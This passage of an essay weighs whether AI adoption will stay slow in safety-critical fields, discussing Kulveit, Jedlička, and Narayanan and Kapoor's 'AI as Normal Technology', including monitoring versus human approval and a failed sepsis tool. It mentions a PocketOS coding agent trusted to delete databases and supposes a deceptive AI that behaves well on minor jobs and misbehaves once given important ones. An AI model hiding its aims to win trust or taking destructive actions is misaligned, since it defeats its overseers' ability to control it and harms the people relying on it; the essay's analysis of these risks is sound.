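Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and countries that hold back on automation will lose out to those that don't. For example, ports elsewhere can keep automating while the American contract lasts. Jedlička makes a good case that the outcome isn't fixed, but resistance could also fail or lead to serious conflict. He argues that some of the most serious disruption may come from how people react to the prospect of advanced AI, as well as from the AI itself. The disagreement is about whether people can limit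 automation for long when their competitors don't.

### Will safety-critical adoption stay slow?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and to give a system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. They prefer monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs to having a person approve every action, which they think often turns into rubber-stamping.

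Their evidence includes a review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, most of which relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. They also describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its accuracy in testing came partly from cases doctors had already recognized. Failures like this give hospitals a good reason to adopt AI slowly. Grid operators' caution about language models and the small number of driverless trucks also fit this view.

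Software fits it less well. Nobody at PocketOS tested whether the coding agent could be trusted to delete databases before it got that power. A deceptive system could also behave well in every minor job and misbehave only once it had an important one. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and predict that AI will help detect it, but a track record would be of little use against a system that was good at hiding its aims.

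They exclude military AI from their analysis, and they accept that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss. Their companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, says AI's social effects three to five years ahead are "anyone's guess". *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects their claim that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs but accepts that their policy conclusions may be right.

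Grid operators may be slow to adopt AI in the control room even when the developers who write their software adopt it quickly. A utility that keeps AI agents away from its circuit breakers is well protected only if agents also can't change the software that operates the breakers without careful review.
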